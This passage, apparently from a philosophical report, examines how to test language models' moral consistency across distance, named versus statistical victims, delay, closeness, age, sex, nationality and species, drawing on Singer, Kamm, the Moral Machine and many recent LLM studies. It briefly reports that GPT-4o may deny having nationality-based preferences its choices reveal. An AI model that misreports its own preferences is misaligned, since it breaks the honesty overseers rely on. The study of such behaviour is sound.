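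Even this case rests on the normative assumption that advice should not depend on which option the question names. Dentella and colleagues are right that some biases are useful shortcuts in the right setting, and they would judge a bias by how well it works in practice. But it is hard to see how hearing "no" to both questions would help someone with a sick roommate.

Their argument also applies to leaving a bias alone, as their car example suggests. Study 4 indicates that chatbot training produced the preference for inaction. If so, the companies that trained the models have already influenced how those models compare acting with allowing, probably without meaning to, and that influence continues if the companies leave the bias uncorrected.

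## Near versus distant victims

Most people condemn someone who walks past a drowning child but excuse someone who throws away an appeal from a famine charity. Both let a death happen, so the distinction between doing and allowing can't explain the different judgments, but distance might. A tester could write one version in which you pass a shallow pond and can pull a drowning child out but will muddy your suit, and another in which a child is dying on another continent and you can save her by donating what the suit cost. The tester asks whether you have to help, and a model that answers "yes" for the pond and "no" for the other continent has flipped.

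The philosopher Peter Singer made this comparison famous in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), an essay about refugees from East Bengal. According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, his core principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle requires you to pull the child out, since a suit matters less than a life, and also to donate, since it applies wherever the victim is. Singer explicitly said it makes no difference whether you can help a neighbour's child ten yards away or a stranger in Bengal ten thousand miles away.

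He wrote that he did not need to "say much in defense" of ignoring distance, and he gave little argument for it. His main reason was that any principle of impartiality, universalizability or equality forbids us to count someone for less merely because he is far away. He conceded that we may know better what a nearby person needs, but thought that fast communication and expert relief workers had largely removed this excuse.

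Universalizability alone does not rule out favoring nearby victims, since "everyone must rescue the strangers near them" is a rule that mentions no particular person. To rule it out, Singer must also assume that everyone's interests deserve equal concern, and that this concern should govern every decision about whom to help. Many moral theories are incompatible with the second assumption.

### What changes along with distance

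Singer's two cases differ in much more than distance. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the American philosopher Peter Unger tried to find out which difference leads people to judge them differently. In one of his cases, a stranger with a badly injured leg asks you to drive him to hospital. You refuse because his blood would do $5,000 of damage to your leather seats, and he loses the leg. In another, UNICEF writes to ask you for $100. You throw the letter away, and about thirty more children die than if you had donated. People judge the driver much more severely, although the donation would have cost a fiftieth as much and saved lives rather than a leg.

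Unger then varied the distance. In one version, the injured man is ten miles away and reaches you on the car's radio, and people still condemn the refusal. In another, you are staying at a holiday bungalow in Haiti, and the letter asks for money for children within a few blocks, some just over the compound wall. People still excuse you for not giving. Unger concluded that the verdicts depend largely on how conspicuous the need is, which he thought morally irrelevant.

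This is good evidence that distance isn't what moves people in Singer's cases. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann reached a similar conclusion in 2013. When their experiments separated distance from factors like cost and group membership, it had no effect on how obliged people felt to help. The contrast argument is weaker evidence about morality, because it relies on a few cases and distance could still matter in others.

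A tester who wants to know whether distance itself changes a model's verdict has to hold at least five other things fixed.

| What usually changes with distance | How a tester can fix it | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the help works | The same machine saves either child and never fails | The model may doubt this more for a faraway rescue |
| Other possible helpers | Nobody else knows about either child | The distant case no longer resembles a famine |
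| Cost | $500 each time, with no travel or wet clothes | Paying a machine feels unlike wading into a pond |
| Repeated demands | You will never face such a choice again | The model may still think of all the other distant children |
| Shared community | You are a foreigner to both children | Sharing a street may itself suggest a bond |

Even Singer could demand a greater sacrifice to rescue the child in the pond than to donate if the rescue was certain to succeed and the donation had only a 40% chance of saving anyone. A tester who lets certainty vary between the two cases will therefore penalize Singer's followers along with everyone else.

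The other items are more disputed. Singer thought the number of possible helpers was irrelevant, since bystanders who do nothing at the pond don't excuse you. Some philosophers reply that each person owes a fair share and has at most a weaker duty to make up for those who refuse. Repetition matters to people who think morality should not take over a person's whole life. A $500 payment that is a nuisance once would come to $182,500 a year if made every day.

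A model may treat one rescue as more certain than the other even when the tester writes "the machine never fails." The tester could ask the model in separate conversations how likely each rescue is to succeed, and discard the pairs on which the estimates differ.

### Kamm's reply

With all of this fixed, the remaining pair is close to one devised by Frances Kamm. You are visiting a foreign country where many children are drowning, and you alone know about them and can save one. To do so, you must put the $500 in your pocket into a machine that will certainly scoop a child out. In Near Alone you are walking past the pond, and in Far Alone it is in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks that your duty to pay is stronger in Near Alone. (One further difference is that you see the children only in the near case. A wall beside the near pond or a camera above the distant one would remove it.)

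Kamm's justification starts from the agent's point of view. What is close "looms larger" for a human being than what is far away, as the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* explains. Kamm argues that morality allows us to act from this perspective, and that if we do, we acquire strong duties to help people near us.

The Utilitarianism.net *Study Guide* to Singer's essay lists salience first among the objections, ahead of repeated demands and emergencies. Singer's defenders can answer that salience explains why nearby suffering holds our attention but doesn't show that it matters more. A common reply is that ignoring a child in plain sight shows unusual callousness. That is a reason to think worse of the person, but it doesn't weaken the distant child's claim to help.

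Kamm needs only one pair of cases in which distance makes a difference to show that it can matter, whereas Singer's claim that it never matters has to hold in every pair. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2004) explains that the standard problem is only whether we have a stronger duty to aid strangers just because they are physically near. What counts as "near" can also be unclear. Kamm imagines someone in one part of India whose arms are so long that she can reach a child drowning at the other end of the country. Whether the child is near her depends on where one measures from.

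### Region instead of miles

A language model has no location, so a tester who asks how much it would give to victims has to decide which ones count as near. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran 51,955 trials in which 16 models read charity appeals and decided how much of $5 to donate. One of the ten experiments placed the victims in the United States, Eastern Europe or sub-Saharan Africa, and matched them for age and severity of need.

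When the appeal described an identified victim, the models gave an average of $4.08 to near victims and $3.80 to far ones, a gap of 28 cents. When it used statistics, the gap was 8 cents. Raiyan attributes most of the effect to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI that gave $4.53 to near victims and $2.76 to far ones. But if all 16 models count equally, it accounts for only about 11 of the 28 cents, so some of the others probably also gave more to near victims.

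Raiyan describes the variable as cultural distance, and the experiment is more relevant to shared community than to physical distance. Equal gifts would not clearly have been right, because five dollars usually buys more food in sub-Saharan Africa than in the United States. A follower of Singer might therefore think the distant victims should get more.

### Named and statistical victims

In this experiment, whether the victim was identified mattered far more than where she lived. Psychologists call it the *identifiable victim effect* when people give more to one identified person than to a larger group they know only from statistics. In the classic experiments the identified person was Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. Raiyan notes that the effect in people is small on average and that a large recent replication found none.

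In Raiyan's main experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to the identified victim and $3.79 to the statistical ones, but individual models varied widely. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave $4.36 to the identified victim and $3.18 to the statistical ones. GPT-5.2 gave more to the statistical victims, $3.95 compared with $3.27, and Raiyan calls such models "rationally inverted." This label depends on a judgment about which differences between the appeals are morally relevant. If identification is irrelevant, favouring victims because they are statistical is also a mistake. Favouring them because there are more of them may be reasonable, but then the two appeals differed in a relevant way besides identification.

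In another experiment, gifts fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million. Raiyan writes that a rational agent would give more as the number of victims rose, but this isn't obvious. A utilitarian cares how many people the money helps, not how many need it, and $5 feeds about as many people in a famine that threatens three million as in one that threatens a thousand. This doesn't justify giving less when there are more victims, but a model that gave the same amount every time would have made no mistake.

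Identifying a victim also changes the proportion of victims that a donor can save. According to *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, a psychology paper on human donors, an identified victim becomes a reference group of one. Helping her solves the whole problem, whereas saving one person among thousands seems to leave the problem almost unchanged. An earlier study by Jenni and Loewenstein found strong support for this explanation and only weak support for three others. The experiments in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* isolate identification better, because donors knew nothing about the recipient in either version and the only difference was whether the recipient had already been picked at random.

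Some philosophers think identification can matter because it concentrates risk on one person. Suppose you can either rescue a trapped miner who will otherwise certainly die, or spend the same money to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of a million people. Either choice prevents one death on average. If we have to justify our choice to each person separately, the miner has by far the strongest complaint, since everyone else faces only a tiny risk of death. Opponents reply that one of the million will probably die, and that this person will lose as much as the miner would have.

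This argument doesn't justify judging a case differently merely because a victim is named. *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* (2026), a preprint on business dilemmas, compares laying off 50 employees with laying off Maria Rodriguez and 49 colleagues. In both versions, 50 people are certain to lose their jobs. But the second also describes Maria as a single mother of three with twelve years at the company, details that bear on need and loyalty. In the researchers' example, 42% chose to protect the jobs in the first version and 67% in the second, but the comparison can't show how much of the increase is due to the name.

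A defender of naming might add that we respond too weakly to statistics, and that naming a victim corrects this by reminding us that the statistics describe people. The flip would then reveal a mistake in the response to the statistical version. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can find triggers of cognitive bias in news articles, lists the identifiable victim effect as a bias. It counts a child's story as a trigger only if the writer uses it to motivate a claim while leaving out or playing down the overall figures. People can object to that use of evidence whatever moral weight they give to a name.

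Raiyan also found that asking the models to think step by step before giving widened the gap between identified and statistical victims from 17 to 42 cents, while asking them to consider lives saved per dollar eliminated it. Raiyan recommends the second instruction as a way to remove the bias. But that instruction tells the models to reason like utilitarians, so it's not surprising that they stopped favoring identified victims, and the result doesn't show that favoring them was wrong.

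### Harm now and harm later

Derek Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. He thought it no excuse that the child had not yet been born. Sidgwick likewise held that, from an impartial point of view, the date of a person's happiness can't affect its value. The economist Kenneth Arrow disagreed, arguing that people may give more weight to themselves and to generations close to them. His argument resembles Kamm's, applied to time.

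Both sides accept reasons other than delay itself for treating a later harm as less urgent. It may never happen, and somebody may prevent it in the meantime. A tester who wants to measure the effect of delay alone has to rule out both possibilities.

In *The Context Sensitivity Paradox*, 58% of responses gave priority to preventing a harm due within 30 days, compared with 41% when the same harm would come over two to three years. The researchers summarised such preferences with a formula:

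*V*(*t*) = *V*₀ / (1 + *kt*)

Here *V*₀ is the weight of a harm now, and *V*(*t*) is its weight if it comes *t* years later. The estimated *k* was about 0.21 for the AI models and 0.23 for people. With *k* = 0.21, a harm ten years away has about a third of the weight of the same harm now.

A curve of this shape, called hyperbolic, can reverse a person's priorities as time passes. Suppose you can protect either 10 people this year or 15 people in five years. The formula gives them weights of 10 and 7.3, so you protect the 10. If both dates are twenty years further off, the weights are 1.9 and 2.4, so you plan to protect the 15. Once the twenty years have passed, you switch to protecting the 10. Someone who ignores delay, or who discounts by a constant percentage each year, never switches like this. A tester could therefore look for such reversals without deciding whether delay matters, as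 long as the risks stay the same.

Other experiments use money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or a different sum in one to sixty months, and found that a hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that Claude and Gemini discounted delayed money much less than people did on a standard questionnaire. It estimates that $100 due in a hundred days is worth about $86 now to the models and $43 to people. We can infer little about harm from either result, since people can prefer money now because they need it or because it earns interest, and they wrong nobody by doing so.

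### Family, friends and strangers

A father who saves his own daughter before a stranger's child treats two children differently, and hardly anyone calls this an error. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a man who stops to ask whether morality permits him to save his wife before a stranger has "one thought too many." Many utilitarians also accept the preference, because they think children do better when particular adults are responsible for them. People disagree more about how far such obligations extend, for example to colleagues or fellow citizens, and about what these obligations permit us to do to others.

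Experimenters disagree about how to classify closeness. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of introspection in language models, varies the relationship between the characters in its dilemmas and treats that relationship as an "explicit bias channel," though it acknowledges that society expects some partiality. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, count closeness among the morally relevant features of a case but also say they are testing for a "partiality bias."

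Sauter and Schirmer used dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule to do some good. In 178 of them, they replaced a stranger with someone close, for example by changing anonymous hostages to "your family." In other versions they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule or described the victims' suffering vividly. They gave every version to 22 models, 60 times each. Most of the shifts made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models, whereas the 132 people in a small survey responded most to closeness, with a shift of 12.2 points. Sauter and Schirmer call it an "open normative question" whether such sensitivity is desirable, and they don't score the shifts as errors.

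Someone who believes in special obligations need not approve of every shift in judgment between near and distant victims. For example, a mother may be obliged to spend her savings on medicine for her own son before anyone else's, but that doesn't permit her to steal the medicine from another patient.

In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), the close person is the wrongdoer. The researchers gave six models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models were less likely to favour reporting the crime when the culprit was closer to the witness. Even so, when asked whether reporting was right, each model had a median "yes" rate above 90% across the conditions. The models predicted that real people would report much less often, and the models' own decisions were closer to their judgments of what was right.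 It may be right to report your brother and also true that most people wouldn't, so a model can give both answers without contradicting itself, though the researchers describe this divergence as an inconsistency.

### Bias or sensitivity

*The Context Sensitivity Paradox* varies naming, closeness, delay and length of relationship together. Each of these four features has two settings, so 15 business dilemmas become 240 scenarios (15 × 2⁴). The researchers varied acting versus allowing separately. Each of 300 managers answered 20 scenarios. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, answered every scenario ten times.

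The researchers publish part of their relevance list. They class the number of people affected as clearly relevant and the difference between "50 employees" and "fifty staff members" as clearly irrelevant. They class naming, closeness, delay, relationships and acting versus allowing as debatable. These debatable features changed the answers of both people and models. A philosopher who wants the same principles to apply everywhere may see bias in this, while one who thinks moral reasons depend on context may see proper sensitivity. The researchers write that their data "cannot adjudicate" the dispute.

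There is little reason to trust their numbers. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers chose the randomness setting for their main results after seeing that it made the models vary about as much as people. They also date their version of GPT-4 to January 2025, months after they say they used it. They put the share of variation they can't explain at about a third in the abstract and almost two-thirds in the results. Better data would not have settled the dispute either, because we could know how often a feature changes people's verdicts without knowing whether it should.

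### What a flip on distance would show

Suppose a tester gives a model Kamm's two cases, differing only in distance, and asks whether you must pay the $500. The model repeatedly answers "yes" for the near pond and "no" for the far one. On Singer's view, the second answer is a mistake, because a child's life outweighs $500 wherever the child is. On Kamm's view, both answers may be correct. Neither view supports the opposite flip, in which the model answers "yes" only for the far pond. A tester should therefore report the direction of the flips as well as the consistency score.

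The result also depends on how much the rescue costs. Imagine a model that follows Kamm and requires you to pay up to $1,000 to save a near child and up to $300 to save a distant one. Its answers for the two children differ at $500, but it answers "yes" for both at $100 and "no" for both at $5,000. A tester who used only $100 rescues would give it a perfect score and might conclude that it ignores distance, while one who used only $500 rescues would give it zero.

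The tester could instead raise the price in each version until the model stops saying that you must pay it. If the two limits differ, the model gives weight to distance. Singer would count any difference as an error, whereas Kamm would want to know which limit was higher and by how much.

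## Age, sex, nationality and species of those affected

Testers can also change who the victims are. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and must choose between two patients who will die without it. In one version a man arrived a few minutes before a woman, and in the other the woman arrived first. A model that goes by order of arrival picks the man in the first version and the woman in the second, while a model that favours women picks the woman both times. The tester has to record the verdict as "the first to arrive" or "the second to arrive", because recording it as "the man" or "the woman" would make the impartial model appear inconsistent.

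### Race and sex

Almost nobody who writes about ethics today thinks that a patient's race or sex affects their claim to the drug, so these are the safest traits to swap in a consistency test. But this agreement depends on a moral premise, that every person's life has the same worth, and a factual one, that race and sex aren't proxies for something else that matters, such as the chance that the drug will work.

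The factual premise is slightly doubtful for sex, because women outlive men by about five years on average. A doctor who wanted to save as many years of life as possible would therefore have a small reason to prefer a woman to a man of the same age. Few people who count life-years accept this. Some say that a policy of favouring one sex would do more harm than good, and others that equality limits how far we may count life-years. Either reply would let the tester treat the two cases as relevantly similar, but a strict maximiser of life-years could reject both. Swapping the sexes is therefore very close to theory-neutral, but it is not at all premise-neutral.

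The agreement also doesn't cover every kind of decision. Suppose a university gives preference to Black applicants in one version and to white applicants in the other. Some people condemn both policies. Others accept the first as a remedy for past exclusion but condemn the second, and they wouldn't consider this a flip. A tester therefore has to judge whether race matters to a particular kind of decision, which is much easier to be sure about for a dose of medicine than for university admissions.

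### The Moral Machine

The best-known experiment on victims' traits, *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), had human subjects. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built a website that showed visitors self-driving car dilemmas like those Oh and Demberg used and asked them to click on the outcome they preferred. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

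The scenarios varied nine things: whether the characters were people or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. In one scenario, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the light, and swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. A single answer to this reveals little, because the groups differ in several ways at once. With millions of randomly varied scenarios, however, the researchers could isolate each factor by averaging over the others. For age they calculated

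effect of age = Pr(spared if young) − Pr(spared if old)

The preference for younger over older people was 0.49, meaning the younger group was spared in roughly three out of four choices. Only the preferences for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong. The preference for women over men was weak, at about 0.1.

An average effect can hide the sort of interaction that Kagan described. Someone who ignored age would score 0. If cases about pedestrians and cases about passengers were equally common, someone who always saved the young among pedestrians and the old among passengers would also score 0, even though age decided every one of his answers.

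In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) turned the pictures into text and gave the dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Oh and Demberg later relabelled this text version. Most of the models shared people's preference for humans over pets and for larger groups, but three of the four slightly preferred to spare the less fit. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain such choices, it often replied that fewer people would die, although he had picked scenarios in which the groups were the same size. These choices are therefore weak evidence of a moral view about fitness.

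The follow-up by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, covered 52 models. They scored each one by its distance from human opinion:

*D* = √[(*a*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*a*₉ − *h*₉)²]

The measure compares the model's nine effects, *a*₁ to *a*₉, with those of the Moral Machine's visitors, *h*₁ to *h*₉. GPT-4 favoured women by 0.4 and Claude 3 Opus by 0.7, so these models were much less impartial between the sexes than people were. Later versions of GPT-3.5 gave almost no weight to age. They would do well on a swap test for age, but by this measure they deviate by about 0.5 from the human preference for the young.

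A model that agreed with people exactly on the other five factors but ignored age, sex, fitness and status would still differ from them. The human effects for these four are about 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the model's distance would be √(0.25 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09), or 0.62. The closest of the 52 real models, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, was 0.6 away. The score therefore can't distinguish a model that refuses on principle to weigh personal traits from one that weighs them in slightly the wrong amounts.

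In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), Takemoto extended the measurements to 75 model configurations and found that the distance from human opinion shrank by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size. He describes this as an improvement in moral judgment. Some of it probably is, since bin Ahmad and Takemoto had found small models that preferred to save fewer people, which is hard to defend. But a model also moves closer to human opinion when it starts to favour the young, and people dispute whether that is an improvement.

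### Forced choices

The Moral Machine did not let visitors answer that sex should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave some of their 2,352 American and British participants a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80% chose to treat children and the elderly equally when they had that option.

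In a reply published with the article, the Moral Machine's creators objected to the wording because the first two options said that the car would "kill" someone and the third did not. The third option could just as accurately have been described as killing children and old people indiscriminately. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had described equal treatment as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, and 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex. On half of the questions, though, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points.

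The creators also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should count. The most common position for sex, fitness and social status was the middle, which meant equal treatment. On social status, the same people had favoured executives over the homeless when choosing between accidents. For age, most visitors still favoured the young. Both methods therefore indicate that people don't want cars to consider sex, but their results differ on age.

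The same problem arises with language models. Xu, Zhu and Yan studied it in nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (2026). In four dilemmas, the model had to choose which of three people to drive home on a snowy night, rescue from the sea, throw out of a sinking hot-air balloon, or hit with a car whose brakes had failed. The three differed in age (8, 35 or 70), gender, dress, colour, race or looks, or the prompt mentioned whether they were disabled. For each dilemma, each model received 50 prompts for each of 7 single traits and 21 combinations, such as age with gender, giving 5,600 answers per model and 50,400 in all.

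The models tended to favour people described as modestly dressed, Black, good-looking or disabled, and to disfavour those described as luxuriously dressed, "yellow," unpleasant-looking or non-disabled. These preferences were stronger when the prompts combined two traits. For example, the models favoured good looks only mildly when people differed only in looks, but strongly when they also differed in another trait. Xu and colleagues suggest that the simpler prompts let the models conceal their tendencies.

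The order in which the traits were listed may explain some of these results. In the researchers' list, "modest," "Black" and "good-looking" each come first in their category, and "luxury," "yellow" and "unpleasant-looking" come last. The models mostly threw the 70-year-old and the luxuriously dressed person out of the balloon, and both are last in their categories. With the car, they mostly hit the 8-year-old and the modestly dressed person, who are both first. If the prompts kept this order, as the printed example does, the models could have produced many of the results by choosing according to position. This would not explain the preference for the disabled person. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary their prompts, and shuffling the lists would show whether order affected the choices. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reversing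 demographic labels for this purpose, and also offering random selection as an explicit option.

Xu and colleagues write that the traits "should not influence" such decisions. Yet one of their reasons for choosing these traits was that "their ethical justification remains an open question." The second statement is more accurate for several of the traits. On a snowy night, most people would pick up the 8-year-old first, because a child is in more danger alone in the cold. A disabled person may be less able to walk home, and somebody in luxury clothes can probably pay for a taxi. Race provides no similar reason to choose one person over another. The researchers combine all seven categories into one measure of bias, so favoring a child because of the cold counts the same as favoring a handsome adult.

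### Age

Age differs from race and sex in that everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. A hospital that favours the young over the old can therefore treat everyone alike over a whole lifetime, as the American philosopher Norman Daniels pointed out, whereas a hospital that favours men over women cannot.

People who give weight to age usually have one of two reasons. One is the *fair innings* argument, which the British philosopher John Harris discussed in *The Value of Life* (1985). It holds that everyone should have the chance of a reasonable lifespan, say 70 years. On this view, someone who has lived that long has been lucky and should give way to someone who has not. The other reason is that saving a young person usually saves more years of life. Health economists often compare treatments by the years they add, adjusted for how healthy those years are.

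Harris also argued against both. He reasoned that a 75-year-old who wants to go on living stands to lose all the rest of his life, just as a 25-year-old does. If each of them values the life he has left, having more years left does not give either a stronger claim.

These views often disagree about who should get the single dose.

| Patients | Equal claims | Fair innings of 70 years | Most life-years |
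|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 8 and 35, both otherwise healthy | no preference | no preference | the 8-year-old |
| Aged 35 and 80, both otherwise healthy | no preference | the 35-year-old | the 35-year-old |
| Aged 75 and 85, both otherwise healthy | no preference | no preference | the 75-year-old |
| Aged 30 with a year to live, and 60 with twenty | no preference | no preference | the 60-year-old |

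In the last row, counting life-years favours the older patient, so "ageism" is a poor name for that method. Some versions of the fair innings argument would favour the 30-year-old, who has had less of life. A tester who swaps only the ages of 35 and 80 could not tell which of the two theories a model follows, or whether it just favours younger patients. With all four pairs, answers that consistently match one column would be decent evidence that the model applies a consistent view about age, and a mixture would suggest that it doesn't. The tester could draw either conclusion without deciding which column is correct.

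### Nationality

*Utility Engineering* used thousands of models' choices between pairs of outcomes to compare how they value lives in different countries. The researchers fitted a score to each outcome, higher if the model chose it more often, and used the scores to calculate exchange rates between lives in those countries. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The researchers call this morally concerning and note that the same model may deny having any such preference when asked directly.

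The view of many philosophers that we owe more to our fellow citizens than to foreigners can't justify GPT-4o's exchange rates, since a language model has no fellow citizens and nothing suggests that its users were mostly Pakistani. A better defence is that people in Pakistan are poorer on average. *Prioritarians* hold that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, and some of them might extend this to saving lives. Most people would probably reply that a poor person's life and a rich person's are worth the same. That reply relies on the same premise of equal worth as the case of race, but a prioritarian can accept the premise and still disagree about whom to help first.

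A model also may not have a single exchange rate. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The 50 outcomes included preventing a death in each of seven world regions. With the score of "no change" fixed at zero, the exchange rate between outcomes A and B is the ratio of their scores, |*μ*A/*μ*B|. If preventing a death scores 3 in one region and 2 in another, the rate is 1.5.

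For a typical pair of outcomes, of any kind from debts to nuclear war, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The monetary price of a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the outcomes about human life in almost the same order in every context, with pairwise correlations of at least 0.96. For Qwen3-30B, the lowest correlation was 0.42.

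It is easier to criticise a model for changing its preferences with context than for favouring one country. An egalitarian and a prioritarian disagree about whether a life in Pakistan should count for more, but neither thinks the answer should depend on whether someone is writing an essay or a video script. The tester still has to be sure that the model is stating its own judgment, because a model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what people on Reddit would say. Trhlik and colleagues concede that they did not separate the two.

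### Species

Many philosophers defend giving priority to human beings, though nobody in these debates defends racism. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argued against that priority and for *equal consideration of interests*, the principle that a given amount of pain counts the same whoever feels it. Giving pain less weight merely because the sufferer is not human is *speciesism*, which he compared to racism and sexism. He did not conclude that killing a mouse is as bad as killing a person, since a being with plans for the future may lose more by dying.

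His opponents often say that humans matter more because they can reason, speak and act morally. The *argument from species overlap* is that newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities can do these things no better than a chimpanzee, so these abilities can't give those humans priority over the chimpanzee. If they do have priority, something else must explain why.

Defenders of human priority have proposed several explanations. Carl Cohen argued in 1986 that rights belong to beings of a kind that is capable of morality, so a disabled human has them but an unusually clever chimpanzee doesn't. Critics answer that we don't normally judge individuals by what is typical of their group. Bernard Williams thought that "he's a human being" is a perfectly good reason for human beings to help someone, whatever that person's abilities. Shelly Kagan has suggested it may matter that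 a severely disabled human, unlike a chimpanzee, *could have been* a person who reasons and plans.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) includes something close to a test pair for this dispute. In one scenario, a human and a chimpanzee with equal cognitive abilities have a deadly disease, and there is medicine for only one. The 296 people in an earlier experiment favoured the human. All seven language models chose the midpoint of the scale, which means that it is equally right to save either. When the chimpanzee had the greater abilities, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee.

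Singer would approve of the first result, while Cohen and Williams would say that the models had missed something important that the people had noticed. A swap test that counts any effect of species as an error assumes that Singer is right. The opposite test, which would count treating the two patients alike as an error, would be just as neutral.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also had the models choose between two humans, one with high and one with low cognitive abilities. Nearly every model strongly favoured the abler human, whereas people showed only a weak preference. The models' apparent fairness to chimpanzees therefore relied on cognitive ability, a trait that most hospitals would forbid doctors to use, and a test of bias against disabled people would give the models a lower score for relying on it. The researchers add that the descriptions drew attention to cognitive ability, and that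 the models might have given weight to any other trait made equally prominent.

In another experiment, two boats are sinking, one with a human on board and the other with up to 100 dogs or pigs. The models nearly always saved the human, more consistently than American adults did and far more consistently than children aged 5 to 9. Jotautaitė and colleagues say that this isn't necessarily speciesist, because the models may have assumed that a human has greater abilities, a longer life ahead or people who depend on her. To isolate the effect of species, a tester has to hold all of these constant, just as a tester of distance has to hold cost and certainty constant.

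Swapping one animal for another avoids the dispute over whether humans take priority over animals. The researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models gave neutral or approving continuations 59.4% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. The argument that we owe cats and dogs more because we bred them to live with us doesn't explain the dolphins. The most likely explanation is that the models reflect Western eating habits, which neither Singer nor most of his opponents would accept as a reason to think a pig's suffering matters less than a dog's.

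### Relevance lists taken from law

Instead of defending her own list of morally relevant features, a tester can borrow one, such as the rules for automated driving that a German ethics commission published in 2017. Awad and colleagues report that rule 7 puts human life above animal life when a car can't avoid an accident, and that rule 9 forbids distinctions based on personal features but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. The English wording in Futurium's *Researchers want to use this tool to learn how machine intelligence can make moral decisions* bans any influence of "age, sex, physical or mental condition." According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the German transport ministry adopted the commission's recommendations.

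Under these rules, a tester can swap the ages of two pedestrians and count how often the car's choice changes. If it changes in 7% of the pairs, the system broke rule 9 in those pairs. Harris, a defender of life-years and a Moral Machine visitor who always saves the child can all agree on that, even if they think the rule is wrong. The tester claims only to have measured compliance with a standard she has named, and no longer claims to have left moral theory out of the test. The imaginary model that ignores personal traits, and is 0.62 away from human opinion, would comply perfectly with the ban. Any move towards the public's view of age would lower its compliance score.

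A tester who borrows a legal standard has to borrow all of it, including its exceptions. Xu and colleagues explain protected attributes by citing the UK's Equality Act 2010, which covers age, race, sex and disability, among other things. The Act does not list dress or good looks, so two of their seven categories need some other justification. It is also less symmetrical than a swap test. It allows employers and others to treat people differently by age if this is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, and it does not count favouring a disabled person as discrimination against someone who isn't disabled. Xu and colleagues report the models' preference for the disabled person as a bias, but the Act was therefore not written to prevent that kind of preference.

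Standards also differ between professions and countries. When hospitals feared running out of intensive care beds in 2020, the Italian society of intensive care doctors said that an age limit for admission might become necessary. Its German counterpart ruled out choosing between patients by age alone. A model that gave the last bed to the younger patient in both versions of a pair could be following the Italian guidelines and breaking the German ones, and neither set would be much help in judging a self-driving car.

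A company's instructions can supply the standard for judging a model. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book holiday activities for customers who never mentioned animals. The activity that best matched each request, such as a bullfight in Seville, was one the researchers classified as harming or exploiting animals. The models avoided such activities in 19% to 65% of bookings. When the instructions described the travel company as one that favours what is good for "the people, animals, and places" on a trip, the avoidance rate rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. Without that description, a low rate is a fault only if one shares the researchers' view of bullfights and camel rides. A low rate when the description is included also means that the agent failed to act on its employer's stated values, which is a fault regardless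 of one's view of those activities.

Measuring a model's compliance with a standard is more modest than measuring its moral judgment, and a model can comply with a bad standard. Hart's example of a law that barred Black people from public parks also specifies which differences between people are relevant, and race is one of them. A system that enforced that law with complete consistency would get a perfect score from a tester who took her list of relevant differences from the law.

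## Testing a model against its own principles

Instead of borrowing her relevance list from a law, a tester could take it from the model, by asking it what matters and then checking its verdicts against the answer. For promises, the procedure might go like this:

1. She asks the model when it is wrong to break a promise. It answers that this is wrong unless keeping the promise would seriously harm somebody.
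2. She writes cases that this principle decides. In one, a man has promised to help his sister move house and goes to a concert instead. In the other, he made the promise to a colleague. Keeping either promise would have harmed nobody.
3. She gives each case to the model in a new conversation and asks whether he did wrong.
4. She compares the verdicts with the principle.

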